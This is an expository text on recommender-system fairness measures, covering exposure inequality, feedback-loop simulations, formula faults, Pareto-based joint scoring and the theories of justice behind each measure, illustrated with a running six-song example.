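The discount affected more of the measures. Switching between types of discount at default settings had the largest effect on Diaz and colleagues' squared distance from target exposure and on the ratio based on expected clicks. Varying the probability that a reader stops at each position changed almost all the scores. Nobody can observe that probability in a stored dataset, so these scores depend partly on the evaluator's guess. Reporting the score for several plausible values would at least show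 how much the guess matters.

### One list or many?

The exposure scores above compare the songs' total appearances across three lists. An evaluator could instead score each list separately and average the results, but this doesn't work for comparing individual songs when the lists are short. Any list that shows two of the six songs has two songs with one appearance and four with none, so its Gini index is 0.67 whichever two songs it shows.

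Rampisela and colleagues found the same fault in a published measure that compares the exposure each item gets from each user with the exposure it would get in a random order. With one list per user, every recommender they tested on a given dataset got the same score, because every list has the same fixed set of exposures. The score can vary only if the evaluator gives each user several lists and averages the exposure over them.

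Group measures can distinguish between single lists, since a list of two songs may contain no newcomers, one or two. For these measures, the question is whether an imbalance in one list may make up for an imbalance in another. Suppose listener 1 sees a and b on Monday, and d and e on Tuesday. Monday's list has no newcomers and Tuesday's has only newcomers, so each list is as unequal as possible, but the split over the two days is equal. If the listener instead saw a and d on Monday, and b and e on Tuesday, each list would be balanced as well. Amortised fairness treats these two schedules as equally good.

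Balancing lists only on average is probably harmless for songs, but harder to accept on a hiring platform. A recruiter who sees only men can't invite a woman, even if a recruiter for another vacancy sees only women. Requiring balance within each list prevents this, as far as the number of places allows.

A service can alternate between two equally suitable candidates for first place, but only a measure that covers many lists will show this.

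This argument works only if the alternation actually happens. If the music service showed the same three lists every day for a year, each song's total exposure would be 365 times as large, but its share would be the same and the Gini index would still be 0.61. A newcomer who is never in the top two gets no compensating exposure, however long the measurement period. The evaluator also has to choose that period, and a year allows much longer stretches of neglect than a week.

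### When the recommender learns from its own lists

An amortised score adds up results across lists that a service has already made. It doesn't show what the service will do after learning from people's responses to those lists. Live tests of this feedback are rare, so researchers simulate it. They train a recommender, let simulated users choose from its lists, add the choices to the data, and train it again.

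Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran 50 such rounds on four datasets of films, music and consumer products. They compared eight personalised algorithms with a baseline that recommends the most popular items. In each round, every user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and usually rated it highly.

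Inequality between items increased over time with almost every algorithm, even though each one personalised its lists. Several algorithms, including two of the accurate linear models, also covered less of the catalogue as the rounds went on. On the sparse product data, a graph-based method called RP³β recommended many obscure items at first, then moved towards popular ones within a few rounds. A single test at the start would have made it look like a good choice for obscure providers.

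Holzleitner and colleagues also tested re-ranking the lists in every round with either xQuAD, which adds less popular items, or calibration by popularity. On the larger MovieLens dataset, both methods reduced popularity bias through all 50 rounds, but only at high strength. On the sparse product data, the benefit was sometimes small.

The simulated users were equally likely to pick any of the 30 items, which amounts to a cut-off of 30 with no discount. Real users favour the top places, so their choices might concentrate faster. The catalogue also stayed fixed, so the simulation can't show how a song released in round 20 would fare against songs with 20 more rounds of data.

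Restaurants, unlike songs, can be full or too far away. Weng, Chen and colleagues built both limits into a simulation in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (October 2026). Using phone location data, they simulated 8,000 residents in the Chicago area and 4,000 each in the Boston, San Francisco and Detroit areas. Residents kept their real schedules, but on each trip for food they chose among 20 recommended venues within reach. The researchers retrained the recommender every week on the previous four months of visits, for about three simulated years.

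By the last six months, between 21 and 71 per cent of the venues had received no visits from simulated residents in the preceding three months, depending on the area and the algorithm. When the team trained each algorithm only once, the figure was 5 to 30 per cent. Retraining accounted for 55 to 75 per cent of the loss. Once a venue had gone four months without a visit, it dropped out of the training data and the system stopped recommending it.

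The size of retraining's effect also depends on the measure. Retraining raised the Gini index of visits by only 6 to 15 per cent but more than doubled the share of venues with no visits. The Gini index was already high without retraining, and it barely changes when a small venue loses its last few visits, even though those may be the visits that matter to the owner.

Accuracy on past data was a poor guide to these outcomes. In Boston, the most accurate algorithm, which sends people back to the places they visit most, left 46 per cent of venues unvisited. An algorithm that also recommends venues with similar customers was about 4 per cent less accurate, measured by NDCG, and left 21 per cent unvisited. Losses were highest in neighbourhoods that had little activity to begin with, and were somewhat higher in poorer neighbourhoods.

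These percentages are not forecasts of how many restaurants would close, because residents in the main simulation followed the recommendations on every food trip, far more often than real people would. A venue also counted as unvisited even if other people, whose real visits the team left unchanged, still went there. When Weng and colleagues lowered the rate at which residents followed recommendations in Boston, the order of the algorithms by income segregation stayed the same. This result supports the comparison between algorithms more than the exact size of the losses. The contrast between weekly retraining and training once is also fairly convincing, because the two simulations were otherwise identical.

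Weng and colleagues tried to reduce the losses by adding a bonus for less visited venues to each algorithm's scores. In Boston, this cut the share of unvisited venues by 54 to 75 per cent but lowered NDCG by 11 to 15 per cent. They also tested xQuAD, whose effect on that share ranged from an 8.7 per cent reduction to a 0.9 per cent increase. Holzleitner and colleagues had better results with xQuAD on films, though not consistently on sparse data. Weng and colleagues attribute their own result to their version of xQuAD, which matches each person's list to the share of less popular venues in that person's past visits. Since this share is usually small, the new list contains few such venues too.

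## Can the scores be trusted?

Even after an evaluator has chosen a cut-off, a discount and a period, the score can be misleading because the formula itself may be faulty. Rampisela observes that researchers have often proposed and used fairness measures without working out which lists would get the best and worst scores or whether the formula always returns a number. Rampisela and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen have since done much of that work. They began with the eight measures of exposure for individual items, such as the Gini index, entropy and coverage, and found that each had at least one of five kinds of fault.

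### Scores that no list can reach

The Gini index nominally runs from 0 to 1, but it reaches 1 only if a single song fills every place in every list. A sensible service never repeats a song within a list, so the highest index that real lists can reach is 1 − k/n, where k is the number of places in each list and n is the number of songs. With two places and six songs, that maximum is 0.67. The running example's score of 0.61 is therefore 92 per cent of the worst possible score, although it looks middling on a scale from 0 to 1.

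Jain's index, entropy, coverage and the fraction of satisfied items run the other way (higher is fairer), and no realistic lists can bring them down to 0. The fair end can be out of reach too, when there are fewer places than songs or when the places don't divide evenly among them. Rampisela and colleagues call this fault *non-realisability* and found it in all eight measures. Where they could derive the lowest and highest scores that lists can reach for a given number of users, items and places, they rescaled the measure to that range:

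$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest reachable}}{\text{highest reachable} - \text{lowest reachable}}$$

For the three lists at k = 2, the correction works out as follows:

| Measure | Fairest reachable | Least fair reachable | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Jain's index | 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
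| Coverage | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fraction of satisfied items | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

On the corrected coverage score, the service is a quarter of the way from the worst case to perfect fairness, not halfway as its uncorrected score of 0.5 implies. The correction accounts for the fact that any service with two places per list shows at least two of the six songs. Corrected scores still differ between measures, with the service 8 per cent of the way by the Gini index and 29 per cent by entropy, because each formula treats unevenness differently.

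On real data the correction changed very little. The team ran seven recommenders on six datasets with k = 10. The Last.fm dataset had 2,823 artists after cleaning, so k/n was 0.0035. On that dataset, the Gini index moved from 0.781 to 0.775 for the fairest recommender and from 0.995 to 0.999 for a baseline that recommends the most popular items. The order of the recommenders stayed the same on every measure, necessarily, because the correction only rescales the scores. The correction therefore matters mainly for judging a service on its own, especially one with a small catalogue, such as an insurer.

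The correction also has gaps. When k equals n, the best and worst scores are the same, so it divides by zero. It assumes that any item may be recommended to any user, whereas most offline tests exclude items a user has already played or bought. Nobody has found a general formula for the fairest reachable score when the Gini index weights places by position. With three items, two users and k = 3, for example, the weighted index can only range from 0.04 to 0.16. Finding the limits for a large dataset would require searching an impractical number of possible lists.

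### Formulas that fail on ordinary data

Entropy requires the logarithm of each item's share of the places. Songs d, e and f have no places at k = 2, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. The same problem arose with every recommender on every dataset the team tried, because each recommender left some items out. Adding up only the items that appear fixes it. Raj and Ekstrand dealt with similar zeros in group measures by adding a small constant, which Rampisela and colleagues avoided because it can add noise.

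The fraction of satisfied items fails in the opposite way, by giving any set of recommendations a perfect score whenever there are fewer places than items. At k = 1, for example, the three listeners have three places for six songs, so the minimum number of appearances per song is 3/6, rounded down to 0. All six songs meet this minimum and the score is 1, although only a and b appear. Rampisela and colleagues did not correct this fault, because changing the threshold would create a different measure.

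They also count it as a fault that coverage ignores how often an item appears, and suggest Jain's index for anyone who needs to measure this. (Their illustration swaps the scores of its two cases. The more even lists should get the higher Jain score, 0.6 rather than 0.51.) "Fault" seems a little strong, since coverage is the right measure for someone who only wants to know how many artists the service has shut out.

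Violation of coverage disparity compares the exposure of similar items, so its score depends on who decides which items are similar. With a tolerance of 0.1, the running example scores 0.23 if a and b are the only similar pair, and 0.57 if a and c are. If c and d are the only similar pair, the formula divides by zero, because d never appears and the measure has nothing to average. Researchers who describe the songs differently, for example by genre or by tempo, could get any of these results from the same lists.

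Another problem with measures that compare exposure with relevance is that their scores depend on items outside the top k, which Rampisela calls *non-localisation*. For instance, the inequity of amortised attention is 1 per place in the running example. If listener 1 turned out to also like song c, fourth in their list, the score would improve to 0.83. If they instead turned out to like f, in last place, it would worsen to 1.17. In both cases, every listener would still see the same songs. Stored data contain the least information about items that users never saw, so this part of the score rests on the weakest evidence.

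### Scores squeezed towards one end

Some measures return nearly the same number whatever the lists contain. *AI-D* (all users to individual item disparity) averages the squared gap between each item's exposure and the exposure it would get if items were ordered randomly. On the Last.fm data, its scores ranged from 0.00002 for the fairest recommender to 0.0007 for the popularity baseline. The baseline's score was about 35 times worse, but a reader who expects a scale from 0 to 1 would call both perfectly fair.

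This happens because the formula averages over the whole catalogue, most of which hardly anyone sees. The same thing happens to AI-F and II-F, the related measures that use relevance. The three lists scored 0.065 on AI-F and 0.19 on II-F. If the service added 994 songs that nobody is shown and nobody likes, nothing would change for the listeners or the six original artists, but each new song would contribute a gap of 0, and the scores would fall to about 0.0004 and 0.001.

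Rampisela and colleagues tested how strongly the measures react by building artificial ten-item lists for 1,000 users from 10,000 items. At the start, every user got the same ten items. The team then replaced one item at a time in nearly every list with one that suited the user and had not yet appeared in any list, until no item appeared twice. AI-D stayed close to 0 throughout.

Jain's index had the opposite problem. When nine tenths of the places in the lists held different items and only one item still appeared in every list, coverage and entropy were about 0.9, but Jain's index was still about 0.01. The index squares each item's exposure, so the one repeated item outweighed the 9,000 that appeared once. The formula for the Gini index gives about 0.19 in this case, which is much closer to fair. The experiment can't settle whether lists that are very diverse apart from one item shown to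 everyone are nearly fair or very unfair.

In 2024, Rampisela and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine measures that combine exposure with relevance. Five of them stayed between 0 and 0.0015, while the separate measures of relevance and exposure ran from 0 to 1. Scores on individual fairness disparity got worse as the lists became fairer and more relevant, because each relevant item that entered the top ten widened the gap to the relevant items still outside it.

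### Do the measures agree?

A researcher who only wants to know which of several recommenders is fairest can ignore the scale if the measures rank the recommenders in the same order. Researchers usually check this with *Kendall's τ*, the share of pairs of recommenders that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

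The exposure measures ranked seven recommenders in similar orders, with τ between 0.71 and 1 on the Last.fm data and between 0.81 and 1 on a MovieLens dataset. The exception was violation of coverage disparity, whose τ with some of the other measures was as low as 0.43 on Last.fm. Measures that ranked the recommenders similarly could still give very different scores. The fairest recommender on Last.fm, a neural method called MultiVAE, scored 0.13 on Jain's index, 0.23 on the fraction of satisfied items, 0.68 on coverage and 0.76 on corrected entropy.

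These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Seven recommenders make 21 pairs, so a τ of 0.71 means that two measures disagreed on three of them. The popularity baseline came last on nearly every measure, so nearly all the measures agreed on the six pairs that include it. The measures can also disagree about which recommender is best. On the MovieLens data, BPR scored best on Jain's index, while MultiVAE scored best on coverage, entropy, the Gini index and the fraction of satisfied items. Many of the correlations were statistically significant under a lenient correction for multiple tests, but none were under two stricter ones. Still, reporting both the Gini index and entropy for the same lists probably adds little to reporting one of them.

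The nine measures that include relevance agree much less. Rampisela and colleagues compared them on four datasets, using four recommenders with and without a re-ranking step that favours less exposed items. The measures fell into three clusters:

| Cluster | Measures | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to relevance | Inequity of amortised attention, II-F, Hellinger distance (which compares how relevance and predicted clicks are spread over the places) | τ of 0.57 to 1 with measures of relevance |
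| Closer to exposure | Two versions of individual fairness disparity, item-side envy, AI-F | τ of 0 or below with measures of relevance |
| Inconsistent | Shares of items better off and worse off than under random ordering | τ from −0.64 to 0.77 with measures of relevance |

Measures from different clusters can contradict each other. Re-ranking BPR's lists on the Last.fm data made them less fair by Hellinger distance, which rose from 0.10 to 0.17, but fairer by the share of items better off than under random ordering, which rose from 21 to 25 per cent. The mismatched lists for the three listeners similarly improved AI-F and worsened II-F.

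The absolute scores are no easier to reconcile. For MultiVAE on the largest dataset, 99 per cent of items were worse off than under random ordering, the Hellinger distance was 0.27, and AI-F rounded to 0.000. Depending on the measure, a reader could call the same lists very unfair, somewhat fair or perfectly fair.

Within a cluster, some measures are redundant. The shares of better-off and worse-off items always produced the same order, since almost every item is one or the other. Item-side envy agreed closely with AI-F (τ of 0.79 to 0.93) but took about half an hour to compute on the larger datasets. The team concluded that none of the nine measures reliably reflects both relevance and fairness, and that researchers should measure the two separately.

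*Stairway to Fairness* showed, using film recommendations, that group measures cannot replace individual ones. A group's average contains no information about how its members differ, so rescaling the group score would not reveal those differences.

### One score for relevance and fairness

Separate scores for relevance and fairness make it hard to choose between two recommenders when one is more accurate and the other is fairer. If the two scores are averaged, the one that varies more determines the result. For example, if three systems have relevance scores of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 and fairness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their averages rank them exactly as fairness alone would.

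In 2025, Rampisela and colleagues proposed comparing each system with what was achievable on the same data. A set of lists is *Pareto-optimal* if no other lists do better on one score without doing worse on the other, and the *Pareto frontier* consists of all such pairs of scores. The method, called Distance to Pareto Frontier, or DPFR, has three steps:

1. Using the hidden answer key, a program gives every user as many relevant items as fit. It then replaces the most exposed items with the least exposed ones, one place at a time, and records both scores until exposure is as even as possible. These scores form the frontier.
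2. The evaluator chooses a weight α between 0 (most weight on relevance) and 1 (most weight on fairness). The weight determines how far along the frontier the reference point lies. At 0.5 it is about halfway.
3. The system's score is its straight-line distance from that point, so lower is better:

$$\text{DPFR} = \sqrt{(R^* - R)^2 + (F^* - F)^2}$$

R and F are the system's relevance and fairness, and R\* and F\* are those of the reference point.

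The frontier for the running example at k = 2 has two points. The first comes from showing only liked songs: a and b to listener 1, a and e to listener 2, and d and f to listener 3. Average recall is then 1, but song a appears twice and c never, so fairness, taken as 1 minus the corrected Gini index, is 0.58. The second point comes from replacing one appearance of a with c. This makes exposure equal but removes a liked song from one listener's list, so average recall falls to 0.83 and fairness rises to 1. Because there are only two points, the formula uses the more relevant one as its reference.

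| Songs shown to listeners 1, 2 and 3 | Recall | Fairness | Average (higher is better) | DPFR (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present lists: a b, a c, b a | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Mismatched lists: d e, a f, a b | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| a f, a b, d e | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| a c, e f, d b | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The average ranks the mismatched lists above the present ones, although the mismatched lists contain only one song that its listener likes and the present ones contain three. DPFR ranks the present lists higher because it squares the gaps, which makes one very large gap count for more than two moderate ones.

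The lists in the bottom row are fairer than those in the row above and just as relevant, but DPFR rates them worse. The formula measures distance from one chosen point on the frontier, so it penalises a system for being fairer than that point. A system elsewhere on the frontier also gets an imperfect score, although the method's name suggests that any point on the frontier would score perfectly.

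The team tested the method with four recommenders, each used alone and with three re-rankers, on six datasets of music, beauty products, short videos, jokes and films. The system that scored best on DPFR was never the one that scored best on measures of relevance, and about half the time it differed from the one that scored best on a fairness measure. Some pairs of measures didn't work because, for example, coverage was sometimes at its maximum from the start, which left no trade-off between the two measures.

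Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) published a longer test in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*. They first checked whether the program finds the true frontier. One user with 100 items and ten places already has about 17 trillion possible selections, so they could search exhaustively only on tiny samples of two to five users and four or five items. On 100 such samples per dataset, the program found the exact frontier in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. This is reassuring about the method in general, but it can't show how close the program's frontier is to the true one for thousands of users.

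The team also showed that if DPFR adds the two gaps instead of squaring them, it ranks systems exactly as the plain average does, assuming the reference point is never worse than a system on either score. The bottom row of the table breaks that assumption, although it seems to have held for their 16 systems. The squared version and the average ranked different systems first in 29 per cent of the 72 combinations of dataset and measures, and in 74 per cent on artificial systems whose relevance ran from the maximum down to 0.

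Changing α had little effect on three of the six datasets. The short-video data show why. Lists made with knowledge of the correct answers could be almost perfectly relevant and almost perfectly fair, but the real systems' NDCG was between 0.01 and 0.04. All of them were about equally far from the frontier in relevance, so the joint score ranked them almost entirely by fairness.

Rampisela and colleagues conclude that DPFR is more robust than the alternatives, and part of their evidence is good. When they varied the weight, a weighted average could change from agreeing with DPFR to contradicting it, while DPFR's rankings changed more gradually. Estimating the frontier from only six points also left the ranking of systems almost unchanged (τ of at least 0.9). On the largest film dataset, this cut computing time from 76 minutes to under three.

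Other parts of the case for DPFR are weaker. The team compared DPFR and the average with two simple counts, of relevant items and of different items in the lists. Leaving ties aside, DPFR usually correlated less strongly with these counts than the average did on four of the six datasets, and the team takes this as a sign of balance. But a random ranking would correlate even less, so a weaker correlation is not enough to show balance. The team also rejects older measures as unreliable stand-ins for DPFR, which is a problem only for someone who already accepts DPFR as the standard.

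### What a sound formula does not establish

A measure can return a number for every input, reach both ends of its scale and agree with similar measures, yet still measure the wrong thing. The Gini index, entropy and Jain's index mostly rank recommenders alike, as expected of measures that all score equal exposure as perfect. Their agreement is no evidence that equal exposure is fair. In the running example, a perfect score on any of them requires the service to show song c, which none of the three listeners likes, as often as song a, which two of them like.

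These tests also don't examine the data that go into the formulas. Rampisela and colleagues note that other researchers have removed ratings from test data to see how this affects measures of relevance, but they know of no such test for measures of fairness to individual items. "Robust" in their paper's title therefore doesn't mean robust to missing likes, although the frontier depends on the likes in the data. If listeners would enjoy a new artist they have never heard, the program that builds the frontier counts that artist as irrelevant, as the recommender may have done.

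The size of a difference between scores is equally hard to interpret. A corrected Gini index of 0.92 shows where the lists lie between two extremes, but not whether they are twice as unfair as lists with 0.46, or whether an artist would notice a drop to 0.90. To find that out, researchers would need to relate the scores to something outside the formula, such as artists' incomes or how artists themselves judge the lists.

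## What idea of justice does each measure assume?

A fairness measure depends on a claim about what is fair, even if the researchers who use it never argue for that claim. Readers can identify the claim by examining each part of the measure's formula.

### Four choices in a formula

Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy concerned with how a society should divide benefits and burdens. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, use it to break measures of group fairness into four choices. They had yes-or-no decisions such as loans in mind, but the same choices come up in recommendation:

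1. Whom does the measure compare? It could be women and men, newcomers and established artists, or single songs.
2. What benefit does it count? Exposure, clicks and recall are common answers.
3. What gives someone a claim to the benefit? A song's claim might depend on how many listeners like it, or every song might have the same claim.
4. What pattern should the benefit follow? Equality is one pattern, and a minimum for everyone is another. The pattern also settles how the formula adds up departures from it.

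The gap in average recall between women and men counts only one benefit, finding songs a listener already likes, so it assumes nobody has a claim to songs that might surprise them. It also treats equal averages for the two groups as fair, so it ignores differences within each group.

Baumann and colleagues use an invented example about a cancer drug to show why the benefit matters. The drug cures everyone who takes it, but some patients suffer side effects. On a scale of healthy life over the next year, a cure without side effects counts as 0, no treatment as −0.4, and a cure with side effects as −0.8. Treatment therefore benefits a patient on average only if their chance of avoiding side effects is above one half. The hospital treats exactly these patients, and patients from a minority group are less likely to be among them.

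Suppose an evaluator counts treatment itself as the benefit and requires both groups to be treated at the same rate. The hospital could comply by treating minority patients whom the drug will probably harm and turning away majority patients whom it would probably help. Both groups would be worse off, but the hospital would still get a perfect score. Philosophers call this kind of argument against equality the *levelling-down objection*.

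The scheme compares only parties with equal claims, so it needs an addition for measures based on merit. If a song's claim depends on its likes, songs b, d, e and f should get equal exposure, since each has one like. But the scheme doesn't specify how much more exposure song a should get for its two likes. Merit measures assume twice as much, but one and a half times or four times as much would also be consistent with treating equal claims equally.

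### Matching measures to principles

Three sets of top-two lists help to tell the principles apart. The present lists for listeners 1, 2 and 3 are a b, a c and b a. If each listener got exactly the two songs they like, the lists would be a b, a e and d f. The lists a b, c e and d f would show every song once. The last two sets differ only in whether listener 2 gets song a, which they like, or song c, which nobody likes.

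| Principle | Example of a measure | Present lists | Liked songs only | Every song once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Gini index of exposure (0 is best) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Proportion to merit | Inequity of amortised attention, per place (0 is best) | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Priority to the worst-off | Lowest recall of any listener (1 is best) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Guaranteed minimum | Fraction of satisfied items (1 is best) | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 |
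| Absence of envy | Largest envy of any listener (0 is best) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No effect of group membership | Change in a list when only the user's gender changes | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Entropy, Jain's index, the variance and most gaps between groups also assume that justice means equality. So does the min-max ratio, although it looks like a measure of the worst-off. Unlike the lowest recall, it can improve just because the best-served listener is served less well.

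Least misery, the measure in the third row, counts only gains to the worst-off. *Prioritarianism*, a milder view, gives those gains extra weight but still counts everyone else's. The result also depends on whether we look for the worst-off among listeners or among songs. For listeners, the best lists contain only liked songs, while for songs, the best lists show every song once, because otherwise song c gets nothing.

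The fraction of satisfied items resembles a guaranteed minimum, but its threshold is an equal share of the places. If six songs share six places, they can all reach the threshold only if each appears exactly once, so a perfect score in this case requires strict equality. A real guarantee would need a threshold based on something other than an equal split, such as how many plays an artist needs to find an audience.

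Envy-freeness doesn't distinguish between the three sets of lists. Its advantage is that it needs no common scale of benefit, because each listener's own taste decides whether another list would be better. Nobody has to judge whether a good song is worth more to listener 1 than to listener 3. That may be one reason envy-freeness between groups doesn't fit neatly into Baumann and colleagues' scheme, as they acknowledge.

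The last row is unknown because researchers can't answer a counterfactual question from stored lists, so some look at the process instead. Wang and colleagues liken process fairness to ethical theories based on duty, and outcome fairness to theories that judge acts by their results. The comparison is loose, because someone could hold that a platform has a duty to give equal exposure regardless of how much good that does.

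### When equality and merit agree

The lists of liked songs give songs a to f exposures of 2, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which are also their numbers of likes. They are perfectly fair by merit, yet their Gini index is 0.28. To see when the two principles agree, let E be the total exposure, n the number of items, mᵢ the merit of item i and M the total merit. Equality gives each item E/n, and proportionality gives it E × mᵢ/M. These are the same only if

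$$\frac{E}{n} = E\,\frac{m_i}{M} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m_i = \frac{M}{n} \quad \text{for every item } i$$

so every item must have the same merit. In all other cases, no set of recommendations can get a perfect score on both.

The Gini index does not depend on scale, so if exposure is proportional to merit, the index of exposure equals the index of merit, which is 0.28 here. On a service where a few songs get most of the likes, exposure exactly proportional to likes would have a Gini score close to the worst possible.

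For groups, only the average merit has to be equal, which is why the two principles agree about newcomers and established artists.

In the example, the case for merit is stronger than the case for equality, because showing song c instead of song a deprives listener 2 of a song they like and benefits only c's artist. The case for equality gets stronger when likes are a poor guide to what an artist deserves, for instance because they depend on advertising, or when the service hasn't yet learned what people like.

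### When past exposure creates merit

The example assumes that the evaluator knows all the listeners' likes. Suppose the evaluator knows only about songs that the service has shown in a top two:

| Song | Appearances | True likes | Recorded likes | Fair share of six places by recorded likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d, e, f | 0 each | 1 each | 0 each | 0 each |

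Measured by true likes, the current lists have an inequity of 1 per place. Measured by recorded likes, the inequity is only 0.33, because a and c each have a gap of one place. Newcomers show no gap by this measure, since they appear to deserve nothing and get nothing.

A simple model shows where this can lead. Let q be the share of listeners who like a song when they hear it, and suppose the service records likes in proportion to exposure times q. If it then makes the next round's exposure proportional to recorded likes, exposure after t rounds is

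$$e_t \propto e_0\, q^t$$

Suppose a recommender gives each song exposure in proportion to its plays in the previous round. Two equally appealing songs that start with exposures of 3 and 1 will keep that ratio forever, and a merit measure based on past plays will give a perfect score every time. If two songs start with equal exposure but one appeals to 50 per cent of listeners and the other to 40 per cent, the first will have about nine times as much exposure after ten rounds. Exposure in proportion to appeal would give it 1.25 times as much.

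Dividing recorded likes by exposure would recover q in this model. It wouldn't work for song d, which has no likes and no appearances. The service has to show d to someone before it can estimate d's merit, so even someone who cares only about merit has a reason to give every new song some exposure.

Errors in measuring taste can also favour what is already popular. Haupt (2025) models a market where the system gets noisy information on whether each consumer belongs to a majority or a minority. If the noise affects both groups symmetrically, the market becomes more concentrated and consumers' welfare more unequal than with full information. Other kinds of noise can raise or lower concentration. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a broader argument by Wagner and colleagues that algorithmic systems reshape the things they are meant to measure.

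Better records would still leave open how a song became appealing. An artist who had early exposure may have earned enough to pay for a better studio, and listeners may now really prefer that artist's songs. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) discusses three views of equal opportunity, from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, that lead to different conclusions about such a case.

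On the narrow view of equal opportunity, people with similar qualifications should have similar chances, however they got them. A merit measure that counts likes without adjusting for how they came about fits this view. On the broad view, people of equal ability and ambition should be able to realise their potential equally well, which is mainly a task for schools and other institutions. On the middle view, decision-makers should discount differences in qualifications that result from injustice.

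Under the middle view, the music service would have to estimate how many likes newcomers would have had with a fair start. It could learn part of this by showing their songs to randomly chosen listeners, but it couldn't learn this way how good the songs would have been if their makers could have afforded music lessons.

### Benefits to the worst-off

An approach from welfare economics avoids levelling down by measuring how much people benefit as well as how evenly the benefits are spread. It uses the *generalised Lorenz curve*, which plots a running total of people's benefits, adding people in order from worst-off to best-off.

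| Lists | Running total of listeners' recall | Running total of songs' appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Present lists | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 |
| Liked songs only | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Every song once | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

*Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) calls recommendations unfair if some alternative would raise either curve at any point without lowering either curve anywhere. The present lists are unfair by this test, because the lists of liked songs give listeners a higher curve and give songs a curve that is no lower at any point. The test doesn't rank the other two sets of lists, since one has the higher curve for listeners and the other has the higher curve for songs.

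By this standard, showing every song once does have a fault, because only listener 2 loses recall to make room for song c. If listeners 1 and 2 took turns getting c in place of a, each song would still appear once on average, but the three listeners' average recall would be 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The running totals would be 0.75, 1.5 and 2.5, so the worst-off listener would do better and the overall total would stay the same.

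To choose among the fair options, Do and colleagues maximise a welfare function:

$$W = (1-\lambda)\sum_{\text{users}} \psi(u_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{items}} \psi(u_j)$$

Here u is the benefit to a user or item, λ is the weight on items, and ψ is a function with diminishing returns, such as the square root. *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems* (Do and Usunier, 2023) gives the example that one more view counts for more for a producer with ten views than for one with ten million. The 2021 paper proves that every maximum of such a function passes the Lorenz test, as long as users and items both have some weight.

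Whoever runs the service chooses the weight λ, and that choice can change which recommendations score higher. With square roots, showing every song once (with turns) scores higher than showing only liked songs if λ is above about 0.31. If recall is written as a percentage instead of a fraction, the threshold rises to about 0.82. The weight therefore means little until someone has decided how much recall is worth one appearance. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on comparing benefits between people, and that clicks and likes may not allow meaningful comparisons.

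They also use the approach to argue against making exposure proportional to merit. They construct cases where moving exposure towards merit makes both curves lower than they would be under any of their welfare functions. In large cases of this kind, strict proportionality reduces users' total benefit by about a sixth. On Last.fm data, they find a welfare-based set of rankings for which both curves are higher than for a merit-based set, although they treat estimated preferences as true.

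Someone who believes in merit could argue that song a is owed more exposure than song d, even if that makes exposure less equal. But that doesn't justify making users worse off too, since merit depends on what users like.

Giving priority to the worst-off can also greatly reduce the total benefit to users. When the team tested friend recommendations on Twitter data, a setting that strongly favoured the worst-off more than doubled the combined benefit of the bottom tenth of users, from 120 to 280. It also cut the total for all users by more than 60 per cent, from about 17,000 to 6,400. Few people would accept that loss for better friend suggestions, though some might if the benefit were job interviews.

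### Do group measures express a theory of justice?

Baumann and colleagues derive the standard group measures from distributive justice by choosing equality between groups as the goal. They suggest that evaluators could choose another goal, such as a minimum average for each group or the highest possible average for the worst-off group.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, three of the four authors, later decided that this link was too simple. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), they point out that most theories of justice are about what individuals should get. Real systems never achieve this ideal exactly, so some people get less than they should. On their account, a group measure tests whether these shortfalls affect some groups more than others, not whether the system comes close to the ideal.

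In one example, a teacher grades students who all deserve a B, giving a B to everyone in a large group and a C to everyone in a small one. The grades are nearly equal overall, but every error falls on the small group. In another example, a bank clerk decides on loans by tossing a coin. Approval rates are about the same in every group, but many people who would repay are refused. An evaluator therefore needs separate tests for how individuals fare and how errors fall on groups.

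The difference matters most for a guaranteed minimum. Suppose the music service should give every listener a recall of at least 0.5. If listeners 1 and 3 are women and listener 2 is a man, both groups average at least 0.5, even though listener 3 is below it. Hertweck and colleagues would instead count the people in each group who reach the minimum. One of the two women does, and so does the only man.

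Raising the lowest group average is meant to give priority to the worst-off, but it can neglect the worst-off individuals if they belong to a group that does well on average. One suggestion is to compare the worst-off 5 per cent of each group.

This is a good correction for group measures, but it applies less to the measures of individual fairness common in recommendation. The Gini index of exposure, for instance, measures distance from an ideal of equality between individuals, and Hertweck and colleagues themselves list it among the tests of the ideal.

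Their claim that a system needs no test for groups if it meets its ideal perfectly is also open to dispute. Suppose every song is guaranteed at least 100 plays, and newcomers' songs all get exactly 100 while established artists' songs all get 10,000. Someone who accepts the minimum might still want to know why the newcomers are all at the bottom.

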